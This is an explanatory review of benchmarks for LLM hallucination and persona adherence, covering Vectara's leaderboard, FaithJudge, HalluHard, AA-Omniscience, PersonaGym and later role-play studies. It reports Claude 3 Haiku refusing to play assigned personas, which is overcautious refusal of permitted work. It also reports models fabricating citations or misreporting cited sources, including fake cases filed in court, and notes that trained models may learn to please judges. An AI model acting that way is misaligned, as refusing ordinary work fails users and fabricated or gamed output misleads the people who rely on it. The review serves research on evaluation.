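Without annotated summaries of an article to include in the prompt, FaithJudge is an ordinary zero-shot judge. Extending it to Vectara's 7,731 articles, with ten summaries each as in FaithBench, would take more than 77,000 annotated summaries, about a hundred times as many as the eleven annotators produced. The FaithJudge leaderboard instead uses a fixed set of 511 sources from FaithBench and RAGTruth that people have already labelled. Both collections are public, so developers could train on them, whereas Vectara keeps its articles private to prevent that. The annotations may also become less useful as models improve, since they record the mistakes of models from 2024 or earlier.

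### Does the leaderboard rank models correctly?

A detector can misjudge many individual summaries and still rank models in roughly the right order, as long as it is about equally wrong for every model. Tamber and colleagues checked this by ranking the ten FaithBench models by the number of summaries in which people had found any kind of hallucination. They then compared that ranking with the leaderboard's and with FaithJudge's.

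Ten models make 45 pairs. The leaderboard, which relies on HHEM, put 16 pairs in the opposite order to the human labels, and FaithJudge reversed 6. Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation, subtracts the number of reversed pairs from the number in the right order and divides by the total. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. Tau is (29 − 16) / 45, or about 0.29, for the leaderboard and (39 − 6) / 45, or about 0.73, for FaithJudge. A random order of the ten models would agree with the human labels at least as well as the leaderboard does about one time in seven.

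Bao and colleagues also report a less damning result. They list the ten models' leaderboard positions next to their human-labelled hallucination rates, and the two orderings disagree on only 5 pairs of models.

| Ranking compared with human labels | Pairs reversed, of 45 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, in Tamber and colleagues | 16 | 0.29 |
| FaithJudge, in Tamber and colleagues | 6 | 0.73 |
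| Leaderboard, in Bao and colleagues | 5 | 0.78 |

Both papers use the same 750 summaries and count all three kinds of hallucination, but Bao and colleagues took the worst label any annotator gave, while Tamber and colleagues took the label that a majority supported. The leaderboard's standings may also have changed between the two comparisons. Many of the models are so close that small changes can alter their order. In the first paper, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash had hallucinations in 50, 51 and 52 of their 75 summaries, so relabelling two or three summaries could reverse the order of any two of them.

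HHEM and FaithJudge were also compared on unequal terms. FaithJudge ranked the models on the same articles that people had labelled, with most of those labels in its prompt. The leaderboard's order presumably came from its full set of 1,000 articles, most of them easier. The 16 reversals are therefore weak evidence that HHEM ranks models badly, and the 5 reversals are equally weak evidence that it ranks them well. Neither comparison covers the longer articles or the newer version of HHEM that the leaderboard now uses.

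### Reasoning models and added material

At the late-2025 launch, several *reasoning models* (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) had poor results. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had hallucination rates above 10%. Vectara had earlier published an analysis of why DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1's training in reasoning.

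One proposed explanation is that reasoning models add material. While working through an article, a model may draw conclusions or recall background, and some of that can end up in the summary. Much of it could be true, in which case a high hallucination rate would partly reflect additions that break the test's rules but might improve the summary for an ordinary reader. This explanation is plausible, but the hallucination rate can't confirm it because HHEM's score doesn't separate true additions from false ones.

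The comparison between models has other weaknesses. Reasoning models differ from Flash-Lite in size, training and perhaps the length of their summaries. FaithJudge's results also don't fit a general rule that reasoning models hallucinate more. When twelve models summarised its 222 articles, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the fewest hallucinated or invalid summaries, with 31, followed by two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32 and o3-mini with 37. GPT-4o had 44. The judge was o3-mini, which may have rated its own summaries too favourably, but that wouldn't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's result. FaithJudge tested older models on mostly shorter articles, so the pattern at launch may still be real. Gemini 3 Pro did not stand out on FACTS Grounding, where it scored within a point of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

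Researchers could test this directly by running the same model with reasoning on and off, then having people label the extra claims as benign or unwanted. If most were benign, users who want background in summaries would have little reason to avoid reasoning models.

### Vectara's interest and outside evidence

Vectara's announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering two paid services, its detector HHEM and a companion product that corrects hallucinations. High hallucination rates help advertise such products, as does a reputation for measuring those rates well. Vectara's staff also worked on both FaithBench and FaithJudge. Their involvement makes the unflattering results for Vectara's detector more believable, because a company has little reason to exaggerate how badly its own product performs.

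Outsiders can't repeat the leaderboard's measurements because the articles are private and HHEM-2.3 is a closed commercial product. Anyone can download HHEM-2.1-Open and run it on other articles, but DEV.co warns that its results may differ from the published ones.

Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists March 2026 results for a detector it calls only "Vectara". Every answer the detector flagged contained a hallucination, but it found only 26.9% of the hallucinated answers. Another method, RT4CHART, found 71.8%, and 84.5% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. If Vectara's detector behaved the same way on the leaderboard, the true hallucination rates would be almost four times the published ones, or about 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. Those figures are only illustrative, since the texts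 are different and Wizwand doesn't give the detector's version. But together with the missed hallucinations on FaithBench, the result suggests that the published rates are more likely to be too low than too high. The ranking would still be right only if the detector missed a similar share of every model's errors.

Newer detectors can also explain their verdicts. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to decide whether a document supports a claim and to write a short explanation. They had a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produce a verdict and an explanation for each labelled pair of document and claim. They discarded examples with wrong verdicts or with explanations that didn't raise a small model's confidence in the correct verdict, then filtered the rest to keep them varied. They trained FaithLens on the remaining examples, and then used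 reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts, the right format, and explanations that led an untrained small model to the correct verdict.

An explanation that only states the verdict could also earn that last reward, since it could lead the small model to the right answer without telling a user where the error is. A useful explanation would have to point to the words in the document that contradict the claim, or show that no such words exist.

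FaithLens did better than GPT-5.2 and o3 on average over twelve tasks, at much lower cost. The tasks include summaries of news and meetings as well as answers to questions, and summaries were among the harder ones. o3's lowest score was 67.8, on summaries of CNN articles, compared with its average of 82.1. FaithBench isn't among the twelve tasks, so the results don't show how FaithLens would handle benign additions or the summaries on which older detectors disagreed. Outsiders also can't use FaithLens to re-score Vectara's leaderboard while the articles stay private, because it needs the document to check a claim.

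## HalluHard: claims and citations over several turns

FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard give the model a document and check the answer against it. When people ask questions without supplying a document, a checker has nothing to compare the answer to. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) therefore tell the model to cite a source for each factual claim, and a judge looks the source up. In their February 2026 results, the best of the 17 model configurations tested still had a hallucination rate of 30%.

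### Questions, follow-ups and citations

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI tools for legal research. GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions from published clinical guidelines and the research questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. Half of these papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have 5 to 30, so the test covers both famous and obscure work. The models' training data probably included the papers, because they date from 2023 or earlier.

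After the tested model's first answer, another language model plays the user, reading the conversation and writing a natural follow-up question. It does this again after the second answer, for three turns in all. The follow-ups build on the tested model's answers, so two models that start from the same question can get different second and third questions.

Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources within the answer. The legal version requires a citation with a page number at the end of every sentence that relies on an authority. A model without web search has to produce these citations from memory.

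Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge instead looks for software that doesn't exist, such as an invented package or a call to `read_jsonl` in pandas, a Python library that has no such function. A single invention fails the whole response.

### How the judge checks a claim

For the other three subjects, the judge is a series of steps run mostly by GPT-5-mini:

1. It extracts the atomic claims that come with a citation. Five claims from each answer, chosen at random, go on to the next step.
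2. It searches the web for evidence, five results at a time, and decides after each search whether it has enough. It can search up to five times.
3. It opens the most promising sources in full, typically up to two web pages and one PDF per search, and keeps the 1,500 or so words most relevant to the claim.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists and matches the citation, and then whether the source fully supports the claim.

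A claim is a hallucination if it fails either check. A *reference failure* is a citation to a source that doesn't exist or whose details are wrong. A *content failure* is a claim that the cited source doesn't support. In one example of a content failure, a model writes that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cites the paper that introduced it. The citation is correct, but according to the paper, the questions must have answers that don't change over time.

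Lawyers have run into both problems. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The nonexistent cases are reference failures, and the quotations would be content failures if they were attributed to real cases.

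The judge is strict about both. It rejected one citation because the model gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. A true claim can therefore count as a hallucination, and the test measures whether claims are grounded in their citations rather than whether they are true. The judge never checks factual claims that have no citation, so it can also miss false ones.

### Agreement with people

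To validate the judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check the claims in ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. They also tried two other automatic judges: an OpenAI model with web search, and SAFE, an earlier method that reads only the short extracts on a search results page. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched.

| Comparison | Reference | Content |
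|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0 | 87.9 |
| OpenAI model with search and the students | 98.0 | 84.9 |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0 | 81.8 |

On content, HalluHard's judge came within five points of the agreement between the two students. But the ten answers contained only about 120 claims, so the margin of error on 87.9% is at least six points either way, and the judge's lead over the OpenAI model is three or four claims. Opening the full text seems to help, since SAFE's extracts lacked the necessary evidence in half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right and SAFE was wrong.

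Raw agreement can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. On research questions, every model without search had a hallucination rate above 75%. If the ten answers were typical of those models, a judge that rejected every claim would agree with the students at least three-quarters of the time. Balanced accuracy would have revealed this problem, but Fan and colleagues report only agreement.

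HalluHard reports a second check on 100 legal claims, in which one person agreed with 94% of the judge's reference verdicts and 86% of its content verdicts. This person reviewed the judge's decisions rather than labelling the claims from scratch, which may have made agreement more likely. The paper reports no similar check for medicine or coding.

When checking content, the judge wrongly rejected some claims and wrongly accepted others. It rejected a claim about a psychology book because the model had added sample classroom questions that weren't in the book, though the students accepted the claim as a fair paraphrase. In a trademark case, it accepted a general rule about puns that the human reviewer thought went beyond what the court had said. As with the FACTS Grounding judges, a model's overall rate is therefore more reliable than any single verdict.

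### What web search fixed

To save money, Fan and colleagues used all 200 coding questions but only 100 of the 250 questions in each of law, research and medicine. The table shows hallucination rates in percent for seven of the configurations.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
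| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

The average is hard to interpret because it combines the share of bad claims in three subjects with the share of bad responses in coding. It also hides large differences between subjects. For example, search lowered Opus 4.5's average from 60.0% to 30.2%, but almost all of that drop came from research and medicine.

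In two cases the rate was higher with search, rising from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus 4.5 on coding and from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking on law. Both increases are small enough to be chance, so they are weak evidence that search does harm. But in these cases search clearly didn't produce the large gains it did in medicine.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report reference and content failures separately. Search cut GPT-5.2-thinking's reference failures from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, and Opus 4.5's from 38.6% to 7.0%. Content failures fell proportionally less, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5.

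Under the published judging instructions, a claim with a false reference automatically fails on content too, so these content figures include such claims. Subtracting the reference failures leaves the claims that cite a real source but misreport it.

| Share of claims on research questions (%) | False reference | Real reference, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 45.7 | 26.2 |
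| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 45.2 | 48.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.3 | 16.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.5 | 70.5 |

With search, GPT-5.2-thinking cited far fewer false sources, but it still attached unsupported claims to real ones about as often as before. Opus 4.5 did so half as often as before. Fan and colleagues think this difference is probably due to the kinds of sources the models cited. GPT models more often cited research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results, while Claude models cited more encyclopaedic pages. If this explanation is right, GPT-5.2-thinking was often citing papers it had found but not read, and Opus 4.5 didn't necessarily read more carefully.

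Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8% but made no real difference to DeepSeek's model. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. More effort also led to longer answers with more references. Since the judge samples at most five claims per answer, a long answer can have the same rate as a short one even though it contains more errors.

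### Why later answers were worse

In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own mistakes, because each new prompt includes the model's earlier answers. To test this, they measured the share of false references in the first answer that came up again later in the research conversations. It ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166).

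Repetition on this scale can explain only part of the problem. Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of its 256 false references, so most of the false references in its later answers must have been new. An early mistake can still lead to later errors without being repeated word for word, for instance if a model invents a court case and then reasons from it.

The follow-up questions may also be harder. In legal conversations, the simulated user is instructed to ask specific questions about precedents, cases or principles, which are more likely to require obscure details. Researchers could separate the two explanations by correcting the errors in a model's first answer and then asking the same follow-ups. If the rate still rose, the questions would be the more likely cause.

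Unlike the other subjects, coding had fewer hallucinations in later turns. Coding conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function or speeding up one query, which leaves less to invent. The scoring probably contributes too, since a short fix has fewer function calls that could make the response fail than a complete program does. The coding results make it harder to attribute the rise in the other subjects to conversation length alone. The conversations are also only three turns long, far shorter than those researchers use to study how models lose a persona.

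### Does faithfulness measure instruction following?

Fan and colleagues chose open questions partly because they doubt that document-based tests measure hallucination alone. These tests instruct a model to leave out information from outside the supplied text, so a poor score might reflect a failure to follow instructions rather than a tendency to make things up.

The argument works for FaithBench's benign additions, such as "Queen Victoria" in a summary of the lighthouse leaflet, which break a rule but are not made up. It poorly explains the unwanted hallucinations the same annotators found, because a model that misreports the leaflet's date has got the text wrong regardless of the prompt's instructions about outside knowledge.

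HalluHard scores also depend on instruction following. A model that omits the requested citations gives the judge fewer claims to check, and so has fewer chances to fail, than one that supplies exact page numbers from memory. When a model can search, HalluHard partly tests faithfulness to documents, because the model has to report accurately what is in the pages it finds.

The distinction hardly matters to some users, such as a firm whose assistant answers from contracts. The firm needs the assistant to obey the restriction and wants to know how often it fails for any reason. The argument does give researchers who want to know why a model fails a good reason to count contradictions and true additions separately. They could also test the model on the same documents with and without the restrictive instruction, to see which errors depend on it.

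### A rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks short factual questions, as FACTS Parametric does. In the results for version 1.1 of 7 November 2026, Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Voss reports that this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. On HalluHard, the lowest hallucination rate for a model without search was 53.8%.

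Gemini 4 Carbon is almost a year newer than the models in HalluHard's February results, so some of the gap may be due to progress. But the same model could easily get 4% on one test and over 50% on the other, because the two rates are shares of different things.

When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in 2025, it defined the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including refusals. Suppose a model answers 450 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4.2%. It gets about 23 of the other 550 wrong and declines nearly all the rest, so it is wrong on 2.3% of all the questions, or about 5% of those it tries to answer. A model that answered 900 correctly and guessed wrongly on the other 100 would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The 45% threshold matters because a model that declined every question would have a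 rate of 0%.

Declining to answer helps a model much less on HalluHard. The judge doesn't count an admission of ignorance as a hallucination, but it doesn't extract it as a claim either, so admissions don't offset errors in the hallucination rate. The rate covers only claims the model makes with a citation.

Models also decline less often when they write long answers. Fan and colleagues gave models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things and saw far more refusals than in the main test. The models declined more often when a paper or artwork was invented than when it was real but little known. HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, describes obscure facts as a "dangerous middle zone", in which a model has seen enough to attempt an answer and fills in the missing details with likely ones.

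A visitor might ask a model who the first keeper at Carrow Point was. The model says that it doesn't know, which AA-Omniscience wouldn't count as a hallucination. The visitor then asks how Victorian lighthouses were run, with sources. The model makes five broadly true claims and cites a real history book for each, but three of the claims include details that aren't in the cited books. HalluHard would give that answer a hallucination rate of 60%.

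## PersonaGym: answering as an assigned persona

*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tests persona adherence, whereas the benchmarks described so far check what a model claims and don't assign it a persona. The model answers questions as an invented person, such as a retired nurse from Italy, and two LLM judges rate how well each answer fits that person. The judges have no instructions to check facts about the world.

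### How a test is built

GPT-4o wrote the 200 personas. Most are one sentence long and combine details such as age, job, home and an interest or cause. Samuel and colleagues stopped at 200 because the personas had begun to overlap. For each persona, GPT-4o picks suitable settings from a list of 150, such as a wedding or a hiking trail, and writes ten questions for each of five tasks, which makes 10,000 questions in all. The table illustrates the tasks with questions Edwin Marsh, the lighthouse keeper, might get.

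| Task | What the judges look for | Possible question for Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Action justification | A reason this person would give for something he supposedly did | You turned a boatload of visitors away. Why? |
| Expected action | The best thing for this person to do in the situation | The lamp fails in a gale. What do you do? |
| Linguistic habits | Fitting vocabulary, tone and style | How would you describe last night's storm to a friend? |
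| Persona consistency | Answers that match the description | Who shares the cottage with you? |
| Toxicity control | Restraint when provoked | What do you really think of the harbour master? |

The judges, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3-70B, each score every answer from 1 to 5, and the benchmark averages their scores. To show the judges what each score means, a language model writes a sample answer for each one, tailored to the persona and question. In one example, an aspiring novelist is looking for inspiration in a library. In the sample answer for a score of 1, she picks books at random, while in the sample for a 5, she chooses books close to her novel's themes and takes notes on their technique. A model's overall *PersonaScore* is the mean of its five task averages.

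One persona is a 36-year-old Australian environmental lawyer who fights illegal deforestation. To test linguistic habits, the model is asked how she would argue in court against a company accused of it. LLaMA-2-13B's answer began with "G'day, Your Honor", named the lawyer as Sarah Jenkins, counsel for the Wakka Wakka People, and accused a company named Timberline Inc. The LLM judges and human raters both scored this answer 4.5. GPT-3.5's answer was a formal speech with nothing especially Australian in it, and both groups scored it 4.0.

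The persona description mentions neither the client nor the company, but the model lost no points for inventing them. A real lawyer probably wouldn't greet a judge with "G'day", so the task may reward sounding Australian more than sounding like a real lawyer. Samuel and colleagues warn that personas can reduce groups to caricatures.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 results covered six models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with a PersonaScore of 4.51, only 3% above the much older GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Haiku came last because it often refused to play the persona, explaining that it was an AI assistant. It still scored 4.94 for toxicity control, presumably because its refusals contained nothing toxic. Samuel and colleagues added four models in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.5.

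| Model | Action justification | Expected action | Linguistic habits | Persona consistency | Toxicity control | PersonaScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.31 | 4.28 | 3.63 | 4.70 | 4.96 | 4.38 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 4.55 | 4.43 | 3.97 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 4.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.47 | 4.28 | 3.04 | 3.47 | 4.94 | 3.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.52 | 4.37 | 3.98 | 4.81 | 4.88 | 4.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.54 | 4.20 | 4.26 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 4.48 |
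| GPT-4.5 | 4.57 | 4.21 | 4.14 | 4.70 | 4.96 | 4.51 |

Eight of the ten models scored between 4.36 and 4.51. Samuel and colleagues conclude that larger and more advanced models aren't necessarily better at playing personas. But they may be better without the test detecting it, because most answers already score close to the maximum.

A later test supports the second explanation. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had each model play the main character in a simulated social scene, with other language models playing the other characters. Within the Qwen3 family, scores on a five-point scale rose steadily with size, from 3.09 at 1.7 billion parameters to 3.81 at 32 billion. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 3.96. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each run used only ten personas and the largest Qwen3 model was also one of the three judges.

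Meng and Chen (2026), in *PsyAgent*, reran all 200 PersonaGym personas on four small models, with Llama 3.3 70B as the only judge. The models scored between 3.13 and 3.63, with Llama 3.1 8B the highest. The closely related LLaMA-3-8B had scored 4.49 in the original test. The two models' toxicity scores were almost identical, so the difference comes from the other four tasks.

The new judge may not explain the gap of 0.86, since Samuel and colleagues had tried several judges, including LLaMA 3.3 70B, on 25 personas and found no significant differences. Meng and Chen also changed the procedure in other ways, such as grading answers in groups of five. Whatever the cause, the gap is almost six times the score range of the original top eight models, so PersonaScores from different papers are not comparable.

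### What separate questions leave out

Each PersonaGym question is independent, so the model doesn't have to remember its earlier answers or respond to someone who disagrees. Marsh could say in one answer that his wife died ten years ago and in another that she died last winter, and both answers would fit a description of him simply as widowed. The test therefore can't measure self-consistency or whether the model maintains a persona through a long conversation.

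A high score on persona consistency may also reflect recall of the profile, since the questions cover attributes already in the prompt and a model can do well by restating them. The eight strongest models scored between 4.56 and 4.81 on this task, compared with 3.63 to 4.26 on linguistic habits, where the description provides less to copy.

*Beyond Recall* (2026) makes a related objection, that a model can keep up a persona's voice without predicting what that person would do in a new situation. This applies only partly to PersonaGym, because its expected-action task does present new situations. But the personas are invented, so the judges have no record of real behavior to check answers against. They can only decide whether an action seems plausible for such a person, and a stereotype may seem more plausible than the choice a real person would make.

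### Fictional characters: CharacterEval and CoSER

CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark from 2024, draws on 1,785 dialogues involving 77 characters from novels and scripts, which provide a record of what each character said and did. It scores answers on 13 metrics with a reward model trained on human ratings to predict the score people would give. This avoids relying on a general-purpose LLM judge, but the reward model may be less reliable on characters and styles unlike those in its training data.

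CoSER has models re-enact scenes by giving them the circumstances and the characters' motivations, from which they generate what the characters say and do. Its dataset covers more than 17,700 characters from novels, according to Wang and colleagues' survey of role-playing agents. Judges score how human the characters seem, how faithful they are to their descriptions and how good the story is.

Shi and colleagues doubt that success with famous characters carries over to ordinary personas, because a model may have memorised the characters and because fiction tends to exaggerate. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested the first concern by writing profiles for 109 known characters and 102 newly invented ones, then running five models on both PersonaGym and CoSER. Models scored at most 0.07 points higher with known characters on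 PersonaGym, and tended to score higher with invented ones on CoSER. Memorisation therefore gave little advantage with these profiles, which averaged nearly 600 words, but it could matter more with the one-sentence personas that PersonaGym normally uses.

The same experiment allows a comparison of the two tests. GPT-4o was the judge for both, and the table covers all 211 characters.

| Model | PersonaGym | Immoral minus moral | CoSER | Immoral minus moral |
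|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 4.68 | −0.20 | 23.55 | −6.53 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.64 | −0.33 | 34.15 | −8.40 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.55 | −0.32 | 32.30 | −5.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.54 | −0.29 | 40.36 | −9.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.46 | −0.35 | 22.06 | −6.00 |

OLMo ranked first on PersonaGym but fourth on CoSER, while DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked fourth on PersonaGym and first on CoSER. The two tests rank five of the ten pairs of models in opposite order, as one would expect if the rankings were unrelated. Because there are only five models and their PersonaGym scores are so close, this doesn't show that the tests measure entirely different skills. But a good PersonaGym score is weak evidence that a model can act out a scene with other characters.

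All five models played immoral characters worse than moral ones on both PersonaGym and CoSER. Part of the gap on PersonaGym may come from its toxicity task, which penalises toxic answers even when they suit the character. This can't be the whole explanation, because CoSER has no such task. Training also seems to contribute. Jun and colleagues compared a model before and after a training stage that teaches it to give the kind of answers people prefer. Its CoSER scores rose for both moral and immoral characters, but the gap between them grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points.

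Jun and colleagues also rewrote moral characters as immoral ones and vice versa. Making moral characters immoral cut Qwen3-235B's CoSER score by 22 points, while the reverse raised it by only 3.5. The direction of both changes supports the idea that models struggle with immoral content rather than with particular characters. But the 22-point drop is much larger than the original gap of 8.4 points, so the rewriting may have introduced other problems, such as inconsistent profiles.

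### Scoring each sentence

PersonaGym gives each answer one score per task, which can hide lapses within the answer. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) score sentences individually in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*. Their personas are personality traits, such as "extroverted", "introverted" and "neither extroverted nor introverted". Models answer interview questions and write essays and social media posts. GPT-4o then skips sentences that reveal nothing about the trait and rates the rest for it from 1 to 5.

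Suppose a model has to write as someone who is neither extroverted nor introverted. It produces four sentences, two rated 5 (very extroverted) and two rated 1 (very introverted). The average is 3, so a method that uses the average would judge the persona a perfect match. Shin and colleagues' three measures give a different result:

- **Atomic accuracy** is the share of rated sentences that fall in the persona's part of the scale. The neutral range runs from 2.33 to 3.67, so the example scores 0.
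- **Internal consistency** measures how much the sentences in one answer vary. On this scale it is 1 minus half the standard deviation of the ratings. The standard deviation here is 2, so the score is again 0.
- **Retest consistency** compares answers to the same prompt. It uses the *earth mover's distance*, the average distance that ratings must move along the scale to turn one answer's distribution into the other's. The score is 1 for identical distributions and −1 for distributions at opposite ends. If a second essay had only sentences rated 3, every rating would have to move two points, which gives a score of 0.

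These measures catch two kinds of lapse that whole-answer scores can miss. An answer can express opposite traits that cancel out, as in the example, or fit the persona overall but contain a few sentences that contradict it. Shin and colleagues found the second kind especially with personas at the low end of a trait, such as "careless" or "close-minded".

Atomic accuracy and retest consistency correlated with the older whole-answer versions at 0.91 and 0.98, so they usually give similar results. Internal consistency correlated with the older measures at only about 0.4, so it adds the most new information.

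The table shows GPT-4o's atomic accuracy, averaged over five personality traits.

| Persona | Interview | Essay | Social media post |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (e.g. agreeable) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Low (e.g. disagreeable) | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

GPT-4o played agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable people well, but often drifted towards those traits when it was assigned a different persona. Shin and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences favours socially desirable traits, which fits Jun and colleagues' results for immoral characters. GPT-4o did better in interviews than in posts, perhaps because the interview questions mention the trait.

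The neutral scores are harder to interpret. Someone who is neither an introvert nor an extrovert may enjoy a party and then want an evening alone. An essay describing both would get low marks for accuracy and internal consistency, even though the persona is believable. Human raters generally agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sentences expressed more of a trait, but that agreement is only weak evidence about whether a mixture of sentences fits a neutral person. Similarly, one kind sentence among Marsh's gruff ones could be a lapse or good characterisation.

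### Can language models judge role-play?

Samuel and colleagues had five people rate 1,500 answers from three older models. The *Spearman correlation* between their ratings and PersonaScore averaged 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was much lower for some tasks, falling to 0.40 for LLaMA-2-70B's persona consistency.

A high correlation also doesn't rule out inflated scores, since judges could rate every answer a point too high without changing the ranking. In one linguistic-habits question, a 22-year-old writer from London describes a favourite painting to a friend. GPT-3.5's answer called the painting "absolutely captivating" and praised its colours and brushstrokes, but didn't sound like a Londoner or a writer. The LLM judges gave it 4.5, while people gave it 2.0. If judges often reward fluent but generic answers like this, that would help explain why so many models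 score close to 4.5.

Adding judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. PersonaArena uses three, with a fourth model to settle large disagreements, but the choice of judge mattered far more than the debate. The panel's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.683. DeepSeek-R1 alone reached only 0.330, while Qwen3-32B alone reached 0.669 and beat the panel on four of the eight aspects of role-play.

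Researchers can also train models on judges' preferences. Shi and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-8B on the transcripts their judges had scored highest, then on pairs of better and worse responses. The trained model beat GPT-4.1 overall on new personas in PersonaArena. The gain may come partly from real skill and partly from learning what these judges like.

*PersonaEval*, a 2025 study by Lingfeng Zhou and colleagues, tests the more basic skill of identifying which character is speaking in a dialogue from a novel, script or video. The best model was right about 69% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. A judge that can't recognise a character's voice is unlikely to detect when a model gets that voice wrong. The task differs somewhat from scoring role-play, though, because a PersonaGym judge is told who is supposed to be speaking.

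The wording and layout of the scoring instructions can also matter. Meng and Chen graded answers under two versions of the rubric, one with its items in reverse order, and averaged the results. This should reduce any bias from the order, but readers can't tell from the averages how large that bias was. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a five-point scale with a seven-point one and found that the change noticeably affected how well judges separated good answers from bad ones.

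### Inferring personality from behaviour

In August 2026, Li and colleagues proposed an alternative named PRISM. (Hu, Rostami and Thomason had used the same name in March for an unrelated method concerning expert personas.) Instead of asking a judge how well an answer fits a persona, Li and colleagues' PRISM asks what kind of behaviour the answer displays. It does this for three aspects:

- *task framing*, or what the speaker is trying to do
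- *interpersonal stance*, or how the speaker treats the other person
- *linguistic style*

For each aspect, the judge model chooses between a description that fits the persona, one that is mixed or unclear, and one that opposes it. For a very agreeable persona, the options for stance are roughly warm and accommodating, unclear, and blunt. PRISM takes the probability that the judge assigns to the fitting option for each aspect and averages the three. If those probabilities were 0.9 for task framing, 0.6 for stance and 0.3 for style, the answer would score 0.6, and the low figure for style would show that the problem was there.

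To test the method, Li and colleagues paired personas with answers that did or didn't match them. In the easy set, the wrong persona is the opposite of the right one, such as disagreeable instead of agreeable. In the hard set, the wrong persona involves a different trait, so the mismatch is subtler. The table gives the percentage of right–wrong pairs in which the right persona scored higher, counting ties as half. The last column gives the percentage of hard groups in which the right persona scored strictly higher than both wrong ones.

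| Judge and method | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Hard groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct score | 98.5 | 78.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5, direct score | 85.9 | 71.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 97.6 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1, direct score | 70.9 | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1, PRISM | 93.3 | 75.9 | 60.3 |

The last column makes PRISM look better than it is, because any tie for first place counts as a failure. A judge that uses a five-point scale often gives two answers the same score, while PRISM's probabilities almost never tie. The published figures imply that Llama tied on 31% of pairs in the easy set. Choosing at random would succeed in a third of the hard groups, so Llama's 3.9% there can't be due to bad judgment alone.

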